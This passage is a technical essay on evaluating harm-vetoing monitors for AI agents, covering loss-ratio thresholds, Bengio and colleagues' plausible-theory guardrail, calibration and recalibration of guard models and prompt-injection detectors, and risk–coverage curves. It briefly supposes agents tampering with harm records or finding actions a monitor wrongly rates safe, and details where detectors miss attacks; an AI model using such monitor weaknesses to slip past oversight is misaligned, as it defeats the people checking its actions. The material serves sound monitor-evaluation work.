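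A limit on one type of error still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false block. Feng and colleagues note that the best rule under such a limit is again a threshold on the probability, and every such threshold implies a ratio between the two losses. A's new threshold minimizes expected loss only if a miss is between 99 and 799 times as bad as a false block. Franc and colleagues prove a similar result for systems that can decline to decide. Whether the designer assigns a loss to declining, limits the risk on accepted cases or fixes the share of cases to accept, the best strategy is to accept cases whose expected loss is below some threshold, with a random choice at the boundary if necessary.

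### Caution about the probability itself

All of these rules start from a probability of harm, which a decision-maker may still doubt after deciding how bad each outcome would be. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose addresses this doubt by blocking an action if the probability of harm exceeds a limit under at least one sufficiently plausible theory.

A number called α, between 0 and 1, determines which theories are plausible enough. The method first ranks the theories by their posterior probability, which is how probable each one is given the data so far. A theory belongs to the plausible set if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. An invented case with three theories shows the effect:

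| Theory | Posterior probability | Its estimate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The probability-weighted average estimate is 0.027, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.05 would pass the action. With α at 0.1, the plausible set contains the first two theories, the highest estimate is 0.03, and the guardrail also passes the action. With α at 0.01, the set also includes the third theory, and the guardrail blocks the action. With α at 0.5, the set contains only the first theory, whose estimate of 0.01 is below the average. So if α is large, a guardrail based on the worst plausible theory can be less cautious than averaging.

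Blocking on the third theory's estimate alone arguably counts caution twice, because the average already includes that theory and a miss is already weighted 19 times as heavily as a false block. If the probabilities of the theories are right, averaging gives the lowest expected loss. But those probabilities partly reflect a starting guess, and the true theory may be one that currently looks unlikely, which is a reason to use the highest estimate instead.

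Proposition 4.5 of the paper shows how to choose α given δ, the acceptable chance of failure. If α is smaller than δ times the probability the system assigned to the true theory before seeing any data, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate in the plausible set never falls below the true probability of harm for any action.

The proof uses 1 divided by the posterior probability of the true theory. Because the true theory generates the data, this quantity doesn't rise on average as data arrive. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its prior. Since α is smaller than that bound, the true theory stays in the plausible set, and the highest estimate in the set is at least as high as the true theory's. The data needn't be independent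 draws from a fixed source, which matters because an agent's actions change what it observes next.

The guarantee requires a very low α when there are many theories. If 1,024 theories start out equally probable and δ is 5 percent, α must be below about 0.00005, so a theory with a probability of one in 20,000 can veto an action. The guarantee also requires the true theory to have a prior above zero. The paper gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise, in which a coin is fair but the learner considers only two theories, that it favours heads or that it favours tails by the same amount. The learner's beliefs never stop swinging between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other.

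A small α can also help the guardrail block tampering with the system's records of harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and a rival predicts when the system records harm. Their predictions agree as long as the recording works, so no data from that period can tell them apart. With a small enough α, both theories are very likely to stay in the plausible set until the recording first fails. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to do so.

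### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, called a "bandit" in machine learning. Each arm has a known list of ten features, each present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features bring rewards. There are only 1,024 possible hidden lists, so the agent can track the exact probability of each. It prefers arms with higher expected rewards, but the machine explodes and ends the episode if a reward exceeds a certain level. The most rewarding arms are therefore the most dangerous. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejects every arm.

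The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail and several limits on the probability of harm. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything, and explosions were frequent. The agent earned more at first, but at a limit of 0.1 the early explosions began to reduce its reward. For intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed much like one that averages over the theories, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse. This small test therefore gives only weak support for the guardrail's added complexity.

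A guardrail given the true theory also allowed many explosions at a limit of 0.1. If each action carried a 10 percent risk, an episode of 25 steps would end in an explosion 93 percent of the time. At 5 percent per action the figure would still be 72 percent, so a threshold that is sensible for one action can be much too high for an agent that takes many.

In a separate run, the agent chose arms at random, with no rejections or explosions, while the researchers compared the guardrail's estimates with the true probabilities. With a large α, the guardrail overestimated harm far more often than the theorem requires, but the overestimates came from the less dangerous actions. For actions whose true probability of harm was 0.5, it usually underestimated the harm. A developer who checked only how often the estimates were too high would have called this guardrail cautious and missed its underestimates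 for the more dangerous actions.

Bengio and colleagues list several open problems, including how to limit overcaution without underestimating harm. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. A guardrail that still counts such a theory as plausible will keep blocking those actions. They suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help. Another open problem is that a real system would have to approximate the probabilities with a neural network, and the agent might learn to find actions that the network wrongly rates as safe.

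### Harm compared with abstaining

Even with a correct probability of harm, a monitor can make the wrong decision if blocking doesn't prevent the harm. If the chance of harm is 6 percent whether or not the system acts, a monitor with a threshold of 5 percent blocks the action and achieves nothing. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guardrail for a system that answers questions with probabilities. The guardrail uses the difference between the predicted chance of a specified harm if the system releases an answer and the chance if it abstains.

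The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), by at least a set limit. Any decrease counts as zero. (The paper calls this limit α, but it is unrelated to the α that selects plausible theories.) An increase from 2 to 3 percent raises the log-odds by about 0.4, and an increase from 0.01 to 0.1 percent raises them by about 2.3. With a limit of 1, the guardrail would release the first answer and withhold the second, although the first adds eleven times as much probability of harm. A rule based on expected harm would be stricter about the first answer. Log-odds are better suited to catastrophes whose probability should stay tiny than to everyday accidents.

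The proposal assumes that abstaining is the conservative option, which isn't always true. An agent halfway through moving a database might have a 10 percent chance of losing data if it continues and a 30 percent chance if it stops. A monitor with a threshold of 0.05 would stop it and triple the risk. The relative guardrail would let it continue, if the guardrail's predictions included the danger of stopping. But it would probably also allow an action that raised the risk from 30 to 32 percent, even if a third option, such as restoring the old database first, were much safer than either. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that cases where abstaining is risky need a separate analysis of the threshold, and that an agent needs a conservative default action or policy to fall back on.

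Small increases can also add up. If 25 releases each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.2 and the increases accumulated, the chance of harm would go from 0.1 percent to about 13 percent without any single release reaching a limit of 1. The paper therefore sets a second limit on the added risk from the whole deployment. To stay under it, developers would have to check the total separately or divide a fixed risk budget among the releases.

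## Are the monitor's harm scores right where it decides?

At a loss ratio of 19 to 1, a threshold of 0.05 is right only if about 5 percent of the actions that score 0.05 are harmful. A monitor is well calibrated when each of its harm scores matches the observed frequency of harm, so that a tenth of the actions it scores at 0.1 are harmful. Monitor A is calibrated at all four of its scores, and monitor B at none of its three.

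A monitor can be well calibrated and still useless. Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues note in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) that a constant score can have no calibration error without ranking anything. If a monitor scored each of the 10,000 invented actions at 0.02, it would be perfectly calibrated, because 200 of them are harmful, but with a threshold of 0.05 it would pass all 200.

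### Confidence in a verdict and probability of harm

Much of the published work on calibration tests harm scores only indirectly. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests confidence, the probability a model gives to the label it chose. With two labels and a threshold of 0.5, a harm score of 0.97 is a confidence of 0.97 in "unsafe", and a harm score of 0.03 is a confidence of 0.97 in "safe". Confidence is calibrated at 0.97 if verdicts with that confidence are right 97 percent of the time.

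Pooling a monitor's harmful and harmless verdicts can make its calibration errors cancel. Suppose it scores 1,000 actions at 0.9, all of them harmful, and another 1,000 at 0.1, of which 200 are harmful. Its confidence in every verdict is 0.9, and 1,800 of the 2,000 verdicts are right, so its pooled confidence is perfectly calibrated. But the actions it passes are harmful twice as often as their scores imply.

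Confidence also loses its meaning when the threshold isn't 0.5. Monitor A blocks the 800 actions it scores at 0.10, so its confidence in those blocks would be 10 percent, even though blocking them is the right decision at a loss ratio of 19 to 1. A vetoing monitor's calibration depends on how closely its harm scores match the share of actions that are harmful.

### What expected calibration error leaves out

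A reliability diagram compares the monitor's harm scores with how often the scored actions are harmful. The researcher sorts cases into bins by score, then plots each bin's average score on the horizontal axis and the share of its cases that are harmful on the vertical axis. A calibrated monitor's points lie on the diagonal. A point above the diagonal marks actions that are harmful more often than the monitor predicted. In diagrams of confidence, the vertical axis shows the share of correct verdicts, so overconfident verdicts lie below the diagonal.

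Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of cases in the bin) × |average score − share harmful|

For confidence, the share of correct verdicts takes the place of the share harmful. Here is the calculation for monitor B:

| B's harm score | Decision | Actions | Harmful actions implied by the scores | Actual harmful actions | Contribution to ECE |
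|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | block | 1,000 | 970 | 60 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | pass | 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 0.001 |
| 0.001 | pass | 8,000 | 8 | 120 | 0.011 |
| All | | 10,000 | 988 | 200 | 0.103 |

B underestimates harm in its lowest band, where actions score 0.001 but are harmful 1.5 percent of the time, 15 times as often as the score implies. Comparing only averages would make B look pessimistic, because its average score is 0.099, about five times the base rate of 0.02. That excess comes entirely from the actions it blocks. Only about 0.012 of the ECE of 0.103 comes from actions that B passes. An ordinary reliability diagram would hardly show the problem, because the lowest band's point sits in the bottom left corner, next to the diagonal, but a logarithmic scale would make it visible.

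Biswas (2026) proves in *Confidently Wrong* that, in general, if a detector gives scores near zero to m attacks in a test of N cases, those misses add at most m/N to the expected calibration error (ECE). Missed attacks therefore affect the ECE less when attacks are rarer. For B, the limit is 140/10,000, or 0.014.

Biswas tested prompt-injection detectors on 838 documents, 60 of which had harmful instructions hidden in them. One detector, a version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.062. That is only slightly below the 0.072 that a detector would get by scoring every document at zero.

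Looking only at the attacks doesn't solve the problem. Biswas also reports the average distance between an attack's score and 1, which was 0.907 for the same detector. A perfectly calibrated monitor can do badly on this measure too, because some harmful actions look harmless. Monitors A and B both have an error of 0.71 on the 200 harmful actions. Another of Biswas's measures, severity, is 1 minus the average score of the missed attacks. It was between 0.99 and 1.00 for all three detectors under every change in the type of attack, while the miss rate ranged from 1 to 97 percent. Any monitor with a low threshold has high severity, since everything it misses scored below the threshold. Severity is 0.994 for A and 0.998 for B.

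A monitor with a low ECE can still let a lot of harm through. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave several language models acting as moderators the same items, about half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking, 0.127, but missed 54 percent of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest, 0.368, and missed 8 percent, but it also flagged 85 percent of the harmless items.

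### The signed test below the threshold

A more direct test, based on the working definition of caution, compares the number of harmful actions the monitor passed with the sum of the scores of all the actions it passed. Unlike ECE, this test keeps the sign of the difference, so scores that are too high don't count against the monitor.

The harm scores of the actions Monitor A passed sum to 20, and 20 of those actions are harmful. For Monitor B, the scores sum to 18, but 140 of the actions are harmful. If B's scores were right, the number of harmful actions would typically be within about 4 of 18, so chance can't explain a difference of 122.

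A tester can find this out by labeling a random sample of 500 of the 9,000 passed actions. B's scores imply that one of the 500 is harmful, but the tester would typically find about eight. Eight in 500 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 3.1 percent for the harm rate among passed actions, which is above the 0.2 percent that B's scores imply.

Confirming that a monitor's scores are high enough takes more work. A's passed actions are harmful about 0.22 percent of the time, as its scores imply. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below even 0.4 percent, a tester would need about 750 passed actions, none of them harmful. Only about a fifth of samples that size from A would contain no harmful actions, so the tester would usually have to label more. Finding no harmful actions in a small sample is therefore weak evidence that a monitor is cautious, though finding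 several can be strong evidence that it isn't.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) give enough figures in *From Detection to Decision* to apply the test to a real detector. They ran the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 on 47,611 examples not used to set it up. With a threshold of 0.5, it passed 39,119 attacks with an average score of 0.0107, so their scores sum to about 420. The harmless examples it passed add to the expected number of attacks, but even if each had scored just under 0.5, the total would be below 3,000. The detector flagged 10 percent of the harmless examples and only 6.8 percent of the attacks.

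These results depend on the mix of cases. Attacks made up 88 percent of the examples, and many of the harmless ones came from sets meant to be difficult. The detector's ECE of 0.821 would probably be much lower in ordinary traffic, where attacks are rare. The signed test also depends on the mix, because a score can be right for one stream of actions and wrong for another, so the sample should come from the traffic the monitor handles.

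### Monitor C: miscalibrated and cautious

A monitor's harm scores can be badly wrong without making it less cautious. Monitor C ranks actions exactly as monitor A does, but it assigns each action ten times the odds of harm, and it blocks at a score of 0.5.

| A's harm score | C's harm score | Actions | Harmful actions implied by C's scores | Actual harmful actions | C's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
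| 0.50 | 0.909 | 200 | 182 | 100 | block |
| 0.10 | 0.526 | 800 | 421 | 80 | block |
| 0.01 | 0.092 | 1,000 | 92 | 10 | pass |
| 0.00125 | 0.012 | 8,000 | 99 | 10 | pass |

C makes the same decisions as A, so it catches the same 180 harmful actions. The scores of its passed actions sum to 191, but only 20 of those actions are harmful, so C passes the signed test easily. It is still miscalibrated, with an ECE of 0.059. The passed actions contribute 0.017 to C's ECE and 0.012 to B's, so C looks worse than B by unsigned error even below the threshold.

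C's threshold is also stricter than it looks, because a score of 0.5 from C corresponds to a true probability of harm of 1/11. That is the right threshold if a miss is ten times as bad as a false block.

Developers can produce a monitor like C by giving harmful examples extra weight in training. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Suppose the developer multiplies this loss by 10 for harmful examples. For a group of similar actions of which a share p is harmful, the average loss at a score s is

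−[10 × p × ln(s) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − s)]

and it is lowest when

s / (1 − s) = 10 × p / (1 − p)

The best score for the model to give therefore has ten times the true odds. Including every harmful example ten times in the training data has the same effect. A training set with a larger share of harm than real traffic also inflates the odds, which is why the scores from the half-harmful data set in the earlier example needed their odds divided by 49. Similarly, the guard in *Safety Reconstructed* compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" explain a text, then converts the result to a probability as if the two labels were equally common. Where harm is rare, such scores should be too high if the comparison is accurate.

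Extra weight doesn't fix a monitor that can't recognise some kinds of harm. Multiplying B's odds by 10 raises its lowest score from 0.001 to 0.0099, still below the true rate of 0.015, and leaves its verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 unchanged. The scores of all its passed actions now sum to 171, more than the 140 that are harmful, so B passes the signed test overall. But in the lowest band, the scores sum to 79, while 120 actions are harmful. A tester should therefore apply the test to each band of scores as well as to the total, since scores too high in one band can hide scores too low in another.

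### Why guard models give extreme scores

A guard model's harm score depends only on the gap between its logits for "unsafe" and "safe". A gap of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a gap of 3 gives 0.95, and a gap of 7 gives 0.999. Even after the guard labels nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by widening the gaps. For a harmful example, the loss falls from 0.05 to 0.001 as the gap grows from 3 to 7. On new text the guard makes more mistakes but the gaps stay wide, so its scores are overconfident.

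Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3 on 500 examples from OpenAI's moderation dataset. Before fine-tuning, the models were very overconfident, with an ECE between 16 and 24 percent on the rest of the dataset. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the correct label directly, reduced this to between 3.5 and 5.3 percent. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for a correct verdict after it reasons in text, reduced it only to between 10.7 and 12.2 percent. Accuracy was higher than after supervised fine-tuning, but most verdicts still had a confidence close to 1. Supervised training on a few hundred examples may be too short to produce the very wide gaps that long training can.

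Yaldiz and colleagues attribute the extreme scores to the reasoning step. The model has usually settled on an answer in its reasoning before it gives a verdict, so the label only repeats that answer. The label's probability then measures how clearly the reasoning reached a conclusion, even if that conclusion is wrong. The reward doesn't correct this, because it is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, whatever probability the model gave the verdict.

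In the tests reported in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, a reasoning guard was allowed to flag only 1 percent of harmless cases, and its catch rate fell to about a tenth of its level without that limit. A guard that gives a score without reasoning first had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3 percent.

### Measurements of guard models

Results from Liu and colleagues, first posted in October 2024, provide a baseline from nine guard models tested on twelve datasets. The best average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4 percent for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4 percent for responses (MD-Judge). ECE varied widely between datasets, with WildGuard's ranging from 4.4 to 33.8 percent on prompts. In the reported confidence distributions, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had confidence above 90 percent.

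On prompts that used jailbreaks, WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9 percent despite an F1 score of 92.8 percent. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. An F1 of 92.8 percent means that at most 13.4 percent of the verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. If the verdicts and confidences come from the same scores, at least 21 of the 34.9 points must therefore come from underconfidence, meaning verdicts that were right more often than their confidence implied.

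Newer guards are not clearly better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* reports an average ECE across seven benchmarks of 9.5 percent for Llama Guard 3, 12.7 percent for its successor Llama Guard 4, and 13.8 percent for the largest Qwen3Guard. The paper's own guard averages 8.75 percent, the lowest of the thirteen guards compared. These averages aren't comparable with those of Liu and colleagues because the datasets differ.

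The same comparison also includes the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the harm score and the outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), and the negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident errors much more heavily. Llama Guard 4's Brier score of 0.127 is unremarkable, but its negative log-likelihood is 1.69, while no other guard's exceeds 0.65. It probably makes some errors with extreme confidence, which barely affects the Brier score.

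Several studies have found Llama Guard models poorly calibrated on BeaverTails, a collection of prompts paired with answers. Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 32.3 percent for Llama Guard 3, while *Safety Reconstructed* reports 26.6 percent for the same model and 27.1 percent for Llama Guard 4. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes extra training that makes guards less sensitive to changes in wording. This training cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35 to 40 percent, but the two sizes of Llama Guard 3 still had ECEs between 23 and 29 percent.

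Hu's results for dedicated guards, averaged over six benchmarks, show why such figures need error rates beside them:

| Guard model | ECE | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 7B | 0.076 | 18.7% | 16.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.092 | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.155 | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.178 | 3.8% | 50.2% |

The general-purpose models in the same study had an average ECE of 0.205, so all four guards were better calibrated. But Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma missed far more harm than the general-purpose models, which missed 18.2 percent on average. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, which accounts for some of its misses. Aegis and WildGuard each trained on data that overlaps with one benchmark, which may make their results look better than they should.

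Training a model to give calibrated probabilities doesn't guarantee them either. Lan and colleagues tested Jev, a commercial model whose developer trained it for this purpose. Jev ranked attacks better than Prompt Guard 2 did, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.541, and the attacks it missed at a threshold of 0.5 had an average score of 0.163.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

Developers can also adjust a monitor's scores after training. The simplest common method, temperature scaling, divides both logits by a number T, which the developer chooses to minimise the negative log-likelihood on labelled examples held out from training. This divides the log-odds of harm by T. If T is above 1, every score moves toward 0.5 but none crosses it, so no verdict at a threshold of 0.5 changes. The ranking of the actions never changes.

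Hu found that six general-purpose models each needed a temperature (T) between 2.7 and 9.0, and that temperature scaling reduced their expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE fell from 0.368 to 0.118, but the model still flagged 85 percent of the harmless items. Lan and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised Prompt Guard 2's average score for the attacks it had missed from 0.011 to 0.287, but it still missed all 39,119 of them.

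Temperature scaling does change verdicts when the threshold isn't 0.5. If T is 2 and the operator keeps a threshold of 0.05, the monitor will block every action that originally scored above about 0.003. An operator who corrects the scores but forgets to adjust the threshold may suddenly see many more blocks.

Temperature scaling works poorly for Monitor B because the monitor gives a score of 0.97 to actions that are harmful 6 percent of the time, and no temperature can bring that score below 0.5. The best temperature for B is about 2.4, which changes its three scores to 0.81, 0.13 and 0.053. This improves its negative log-likelihood but raises its ECE from 0.103 to 0.116. The ECE of the language model that Lan and colleagues used as a judge also rose after scaling, from 0.221 to 0.269.

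The rescaled B also passes the signed test, because the scores of its passed actions now sum to about 554. Yet at a threshold of 0.5 it misses the same 140 harmful actions, so a cautious monitor must also block when in doubt. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false block, the threshold should be 0.05, and B shouldn't pass actions it scores at 0.13. At that threshold, the rescaled B would block everything.

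A temperature fitted on one dataset may not work on others. Liu and colleagues fitted theirs on one small dataset, XSTest, and applied it to the rest. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 14.4 to 14.0 percent, and MD-Judge's on responses rose from 11.4 to 14.5 percent. Hu's much larger improvements came from fitting on one half of a collection and testing on the other half. The guard without reasoning in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* already had a low ECE of 4.3 percent, and a single temperature reduced it to 1.5 percent.

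Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. The developer gives the guard an input with no content, such as a space or "N/A", records the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", and divides each label's later probabilities by its recorded one. *UniGuard* (2026) explains that this can reveal a default preference for one label. Such preferences can be strong. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", OLMo-2-7B went from missing 80 percent of the immoral actions in one benchmark to missing 2 percent, while its false alarm rate rose from 3 to 73 percent.

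Llama Guard 3 gives a blank prompt a 90.5 percent probability of being safe, so contextual calibration multiplies its odds of harm by about 9.5, close to the factor that separates monitor C from monitor A. For WildGuard, the probability is 99.5 percent, so the odds are multiplied by 199. After the correction, WildGuard's ECE fell from 6.3 to 0.1 percent on HarmBench, where every prompt is harmful, but rose from 33.8 to 58.7 percent on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most are harmless. We would expect both changes if the corrected guard called almost everything unsafe.

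A variant called batch calibration estimates bias from the average verdict on a batch of real inputs instead of the verdict on a blank input. When most of the batch is harmful, the method wrongly corrects for the harm as if it were bias and lowers the scores. Batch calibration raised Llama Guard 3's expected calibration error (ECE) on HarmBench from 8.8 to 23.3 percent.

Platt scaling uses labelled examples to fit two numbers, a and b:

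new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b fixed at 0. Letting b vary allows Platt scaling to repair monitor C exactly, with a = 1 and b = −ln(10), or about −2.3. But if the operator leaves the threshold at 0.5, the repaired monitor becomes less cautious, blocking only 200 actions and missing 100 harmful ones instead of 20. To keep the same verdicts, the operator has to lower the threshold to 1/11, or to the 0.05 that monitor A uses.

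Isotonic regression sorts the labelled examples by score and fits the best set of steps that never go down, without assuming a particular formula. It merges neighbouring groups whenever the one with the higher score has the lower harm rate, so it can create ties but never reverses the order of two actions. It needs more data than the other methods, especially where harm is rare. With 100 labelled actions from B's lowest band, there is a 22 percent chance that none is harmful, and the method would then set the score to exactly 0, which would mean that such actions never do harm. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman test all three label-based methods in *CorrectGuard*, on models that estimate whether a guardrail's verdict is correct, and they too find that calibration can deteriorate on unfamiliar datasets.

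With enough labelled actions, isotonic regression would change B's scores to 0.06, 0.02 and 0.015. At a threshold of 0.05, the recalibrated B would block the same 1,000 actions as the original and miss the same 140 harmful ones. But the scores of its passed actions would sum to 140 instead of 18, so the operator would know how many harmful actions were getting through.

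## What does a risk–coverage curve show about a monitor?

After recalibrating monitor B, the operator knows that 140 harmful actions are getting through, but recalibration doesn't stop any of them. The operator could make the monitor block more actions. A risk–coverage curve shows how much harm that would prevent by plotting the harm rate among passed actions against the share of actions that pass.

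The curve comes from selective classification, the study of models that may decline to answer. Researchers usually trace the field to Chow's reject option. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) credits El-Yaniv and Wiener with recasting the problem in 2010 as a trade-off between the share of cases a model answers and its error rate on those cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv extended the approach to deep neural networks in 2017. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, describe later methods, some of which set a threshold on the model's confidence, while others train the model jointly to predict and to decline.

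### Building the curve

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, define a selective classifier as a prediction function paired with a selection function g, which is 1 when the system answers and 0 when it abstains. Coverage is the average of g. Selective risk is the average of the loss times g, divided by coverage. For a vetoing monitor, g is 1 when the harm score is below the threshold, and the loss is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one. The definitions then become:

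coverage = actions passed / all actions

selective risk = harmful actions passed / actions passed

A risk–coverage curve plots the share of admitted actions that are harmful (risk) against the share of all actions admitted (coverage), as actions are admitted one at a time from the lowest harm score to the highest. Monitor A gives its lowest score to 8,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, so its risk at 80 percent coverage is 10/8,000. The next 1,000 actions include 10 more harmful ones, so its risk at 90 percent coverage is 20/9,000.

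| Coverage | Harm rate, monitor A | Harm rate, monitor B | Harm rate, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.125% | 1.5% | 2% |
| 90% (in use) | 0.22% | 1.56% | 2% |
| 98% | 1.02% | 1.92% | 2% |
| 100% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

B gives the same score to its last 1,000 actions, so its figure at 98 percent coverage is calculated as if it admitted 800 of them at random. All the curves end at the base rate, because at full coverage a monitor blocks nothing.

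Monitor C has the same curve as A because it ranks the actions in the same order. So a good curve is not evidence that a monitor is calibrated. As Eusebi and colleagues point out, a score can rank cases almost perfectly even when its numerical values are wrong.

The curve also adds little information to an ROC curve. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, for two models of equal accuracy, one has the better ROC curve everywhere if and only if its risk–coverage curve is also better everywhere. For monitors, the base rate of harmful actions takes the place of accuracy, and it is the same for all monitors tested on the same actions. The advantage of the risk–coverage curve is that an operator can read off how much harm gets through and how many actions will need someone else's attention.

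### Harm among passed actions and errors among verdicts

Most published curves instead measure errors among all the monitor's own verdicts. The system ranks its verdicts by confidence, sends the least confident to a person, and counts the errors among the rest. A false block counts as much as a miss, and coverage includes actions the monitor blocks without asking anyone.

By this measure, monitor B does much better when it can escalate. Without escalation, it gets 1,080 of its 10,000 verdicts wrong, or 10.8 percent, and 940 of those errors are false blocks. Its least confident verdicts are the 1,000 blocks at a score of 0.97, because its passes all have a confidence of 0.99 or more. If it escalates those blocks, 140 of the remaining 9,000 verdicts are wrong, or 1.56 percent.

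The same 140 harmful actions still run, because escalation helped only the harmless actions that B would have blocked. When harm is rare, a curve of verdict errors mostly reflects false blocks, so showing that a monitor is cautious requires a curve of harm among the actions it passes.

### Steep, flat and falling curves

If a monitor's abstentions track risk, its curve drops steeply as coverage falls from 100 percent. Monitor A nearly halves the harm rate among the remaining actions by blocking the 2 percent with the highest scores. Also blocking the next 8 percent reduces the harm rate to about a ninth of the base rate.

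B's curve is much flatter. Blocking another 1,000 actions, which reduces coverage from 90 to 80 percent, lowers the harm rate only from 1.56 to 1.5 percent. A completely flat curve would mean the monitor blocks harmful and harmless actions in proportion to their numbers, as random blocking does.

Hu found similar differences in the verdict errors of language models acting as moderators:

| Model | Error rate, all verdicts | Most confident 80% | Most confident 50% |
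|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B flags most harmless items, and even if a person reviewed half its verdicts, a third of the unreviewed ones would be wrong. Still, for every model, using confidence to choose which verdicts to review worked better than choosing at random, though OLMo gained the least.

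A curve can also fall as coverage rises, which means the cases a system rates safest are riskier than those it rates slightly less safe. Suppose B gave a score of 0.0001 to 1,000 of the 8,000 actions in its lowest band, and those 1,000 included 60 of the band's 120 harmful actions. Its curve would start at a risk of 6 percent and fall to 1.5 percent at 80 percent coverage. Blocking more actions would not stop those 60 until the monitor was blocking almost everything.

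This happens in real detectors. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested ten Android malware classifiers and four variants of another method, with sixteen confidence scores in all. The typical error rate across all verdicts was 8.1 percent. One classifier, DRMD, had an error rate of 13 percent among its most confident 1 percent of verdicts and 5.5 percent among its most confident 10 percent. The top 1 percent is only about 17 to 56 apps a month, but these rates are averages over 30 months and five training runs.

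Another classifier, CADE, did worse. Its confidence score depends on how far an app lies from the centre of each class in the training data, on the assumption that errors come from unfamiliar apps. In this data, errors were concentrated among apps that looked typical. The error rate was 16.8 percent at 1 percent coverage and stayed above 8.1 percent until coverage reached about 35 percent. Ranking the same verdicts by class probability gave an error rate of 9.5 percent at 1 percent coverage. A vetoing monitor that relied on unfamiliarity could fail in the same way against harmful actions disguised as routine ones.

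Ranking errors better doesn't always improve the verdicts that remain. The researchers set thresholds to refer about 400 apps a month to analysts, and for nine of the sixteen scores this lowered the F1 of the accepted verdicts. Two of the scores were applied to the same verdicts from a classifier called HCC. The one that ranked errors better lowered F1 from 39.1 to 25.8 percent, while the other raised it to 43.2 percent. F1 falls when the apps a score rates as most uncertain are mainly ones the classifier has correctly flagged, because referring them removes correct detections. Escalating a harmful action doesn't reduce safety if the action waits for a competent reviewer, so this drop in F1 would not by itself count against a vetoing monitor's caution.

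### The area under the curve

The area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC, averages the selective risk over every coverage level. For N actions in order of harm score, with R(k) the risk among the first k:

AURC = (1/N) × [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(N)]

Lower is better. With a random order the risk equals the base rate r at every coverage, so the AURC is r. An ideal order admits every harmless action before any harmful one, which for large N gives

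ideal AURC = r + (1 − r) × ln(1 − r)

At a base rate of 2 percent, random ordering has an AURC of 2 percent and ideal ordering has an AURC of 0.02 percent. If tied actions enter in random order, monitor A's AURC is 0.20 percent and monitor B's is 1.53 percent.

Tied scores need careful handling. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) reports that some older software places tied cases in the order they appear in the data, which adds considerable noise when many scores are exactly 0 or 1. The reasoning guard described earlier has 99.8 percent of its scores at those extremes, so its curve has hardly any real points between its ends.

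A more basic fault is that AURC depends on the base error rate as well as the ranking, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) explains. If a fifth of all actions were harmful and A separated them from harmless ones just as well as before, its AURC would be 3.9 percent, two and a half times B's figure at a base rate of 2 percent, even though A is the much better monitor. AURC values from different test sets are therefore a poor guide to which monitor ranks better.

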